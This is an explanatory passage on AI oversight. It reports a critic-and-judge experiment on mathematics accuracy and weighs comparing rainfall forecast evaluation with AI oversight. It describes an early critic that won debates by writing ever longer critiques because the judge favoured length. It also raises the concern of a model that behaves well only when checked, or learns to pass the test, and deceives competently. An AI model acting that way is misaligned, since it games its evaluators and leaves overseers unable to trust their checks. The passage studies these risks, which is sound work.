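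Adding a critic that argued against each solution slowed the decline. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so the critic recovered 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer, which matters more because developers without known answers could not see the peak and stop there.

In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it, and a restriction that works for mathematics may not suit a task that needs a longer explanation.

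### Arguments for and against the comparison

The best argument for comparing forecast evaluation with AI oversight is that some of the mathematics is identical, including the reason shared errors go unnoticed. Rain is also the easier case, since it has a definite value and does not react to tests. If a method fails on rain because its sources share errors, people should hesitate to use it on AI systems that also share errors. Researchers can later install a rain gauge in a district that had none and check whether the method worked there. By doing this in many districts, they could learn how often methods that succeed in well-observed places also succeed elsewhere.

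A critic can reply that the comparison leaves out the failure people fear most, an AI that behaves well because someone is checking. Years of success with rain gauges would not address that concern. Recchia and colleagues found that many of their successful participants caught the model contradicting itself, but warn that catching contradictions would not work against a competently deceptive model.

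The comparison can also make AI oversight look harder than it is. Nobody can rerun a monsoon with the same clouds and different soil, but an evaluator can run a model a thousand times, change one fact in the question, examine the model's internal state or train a copy with a known fault. These experiments can reveal faults that passive observation never would.

Both sides are partly right. The rainfall results are a good reason to distrust an oversight method that depends on independent errors when nobody has shown that the errors are independent. But a method's success on rainfall is weak evidence that it can be trusted to oversee a model because, unlike rainfall, a model can learn to pass the test.
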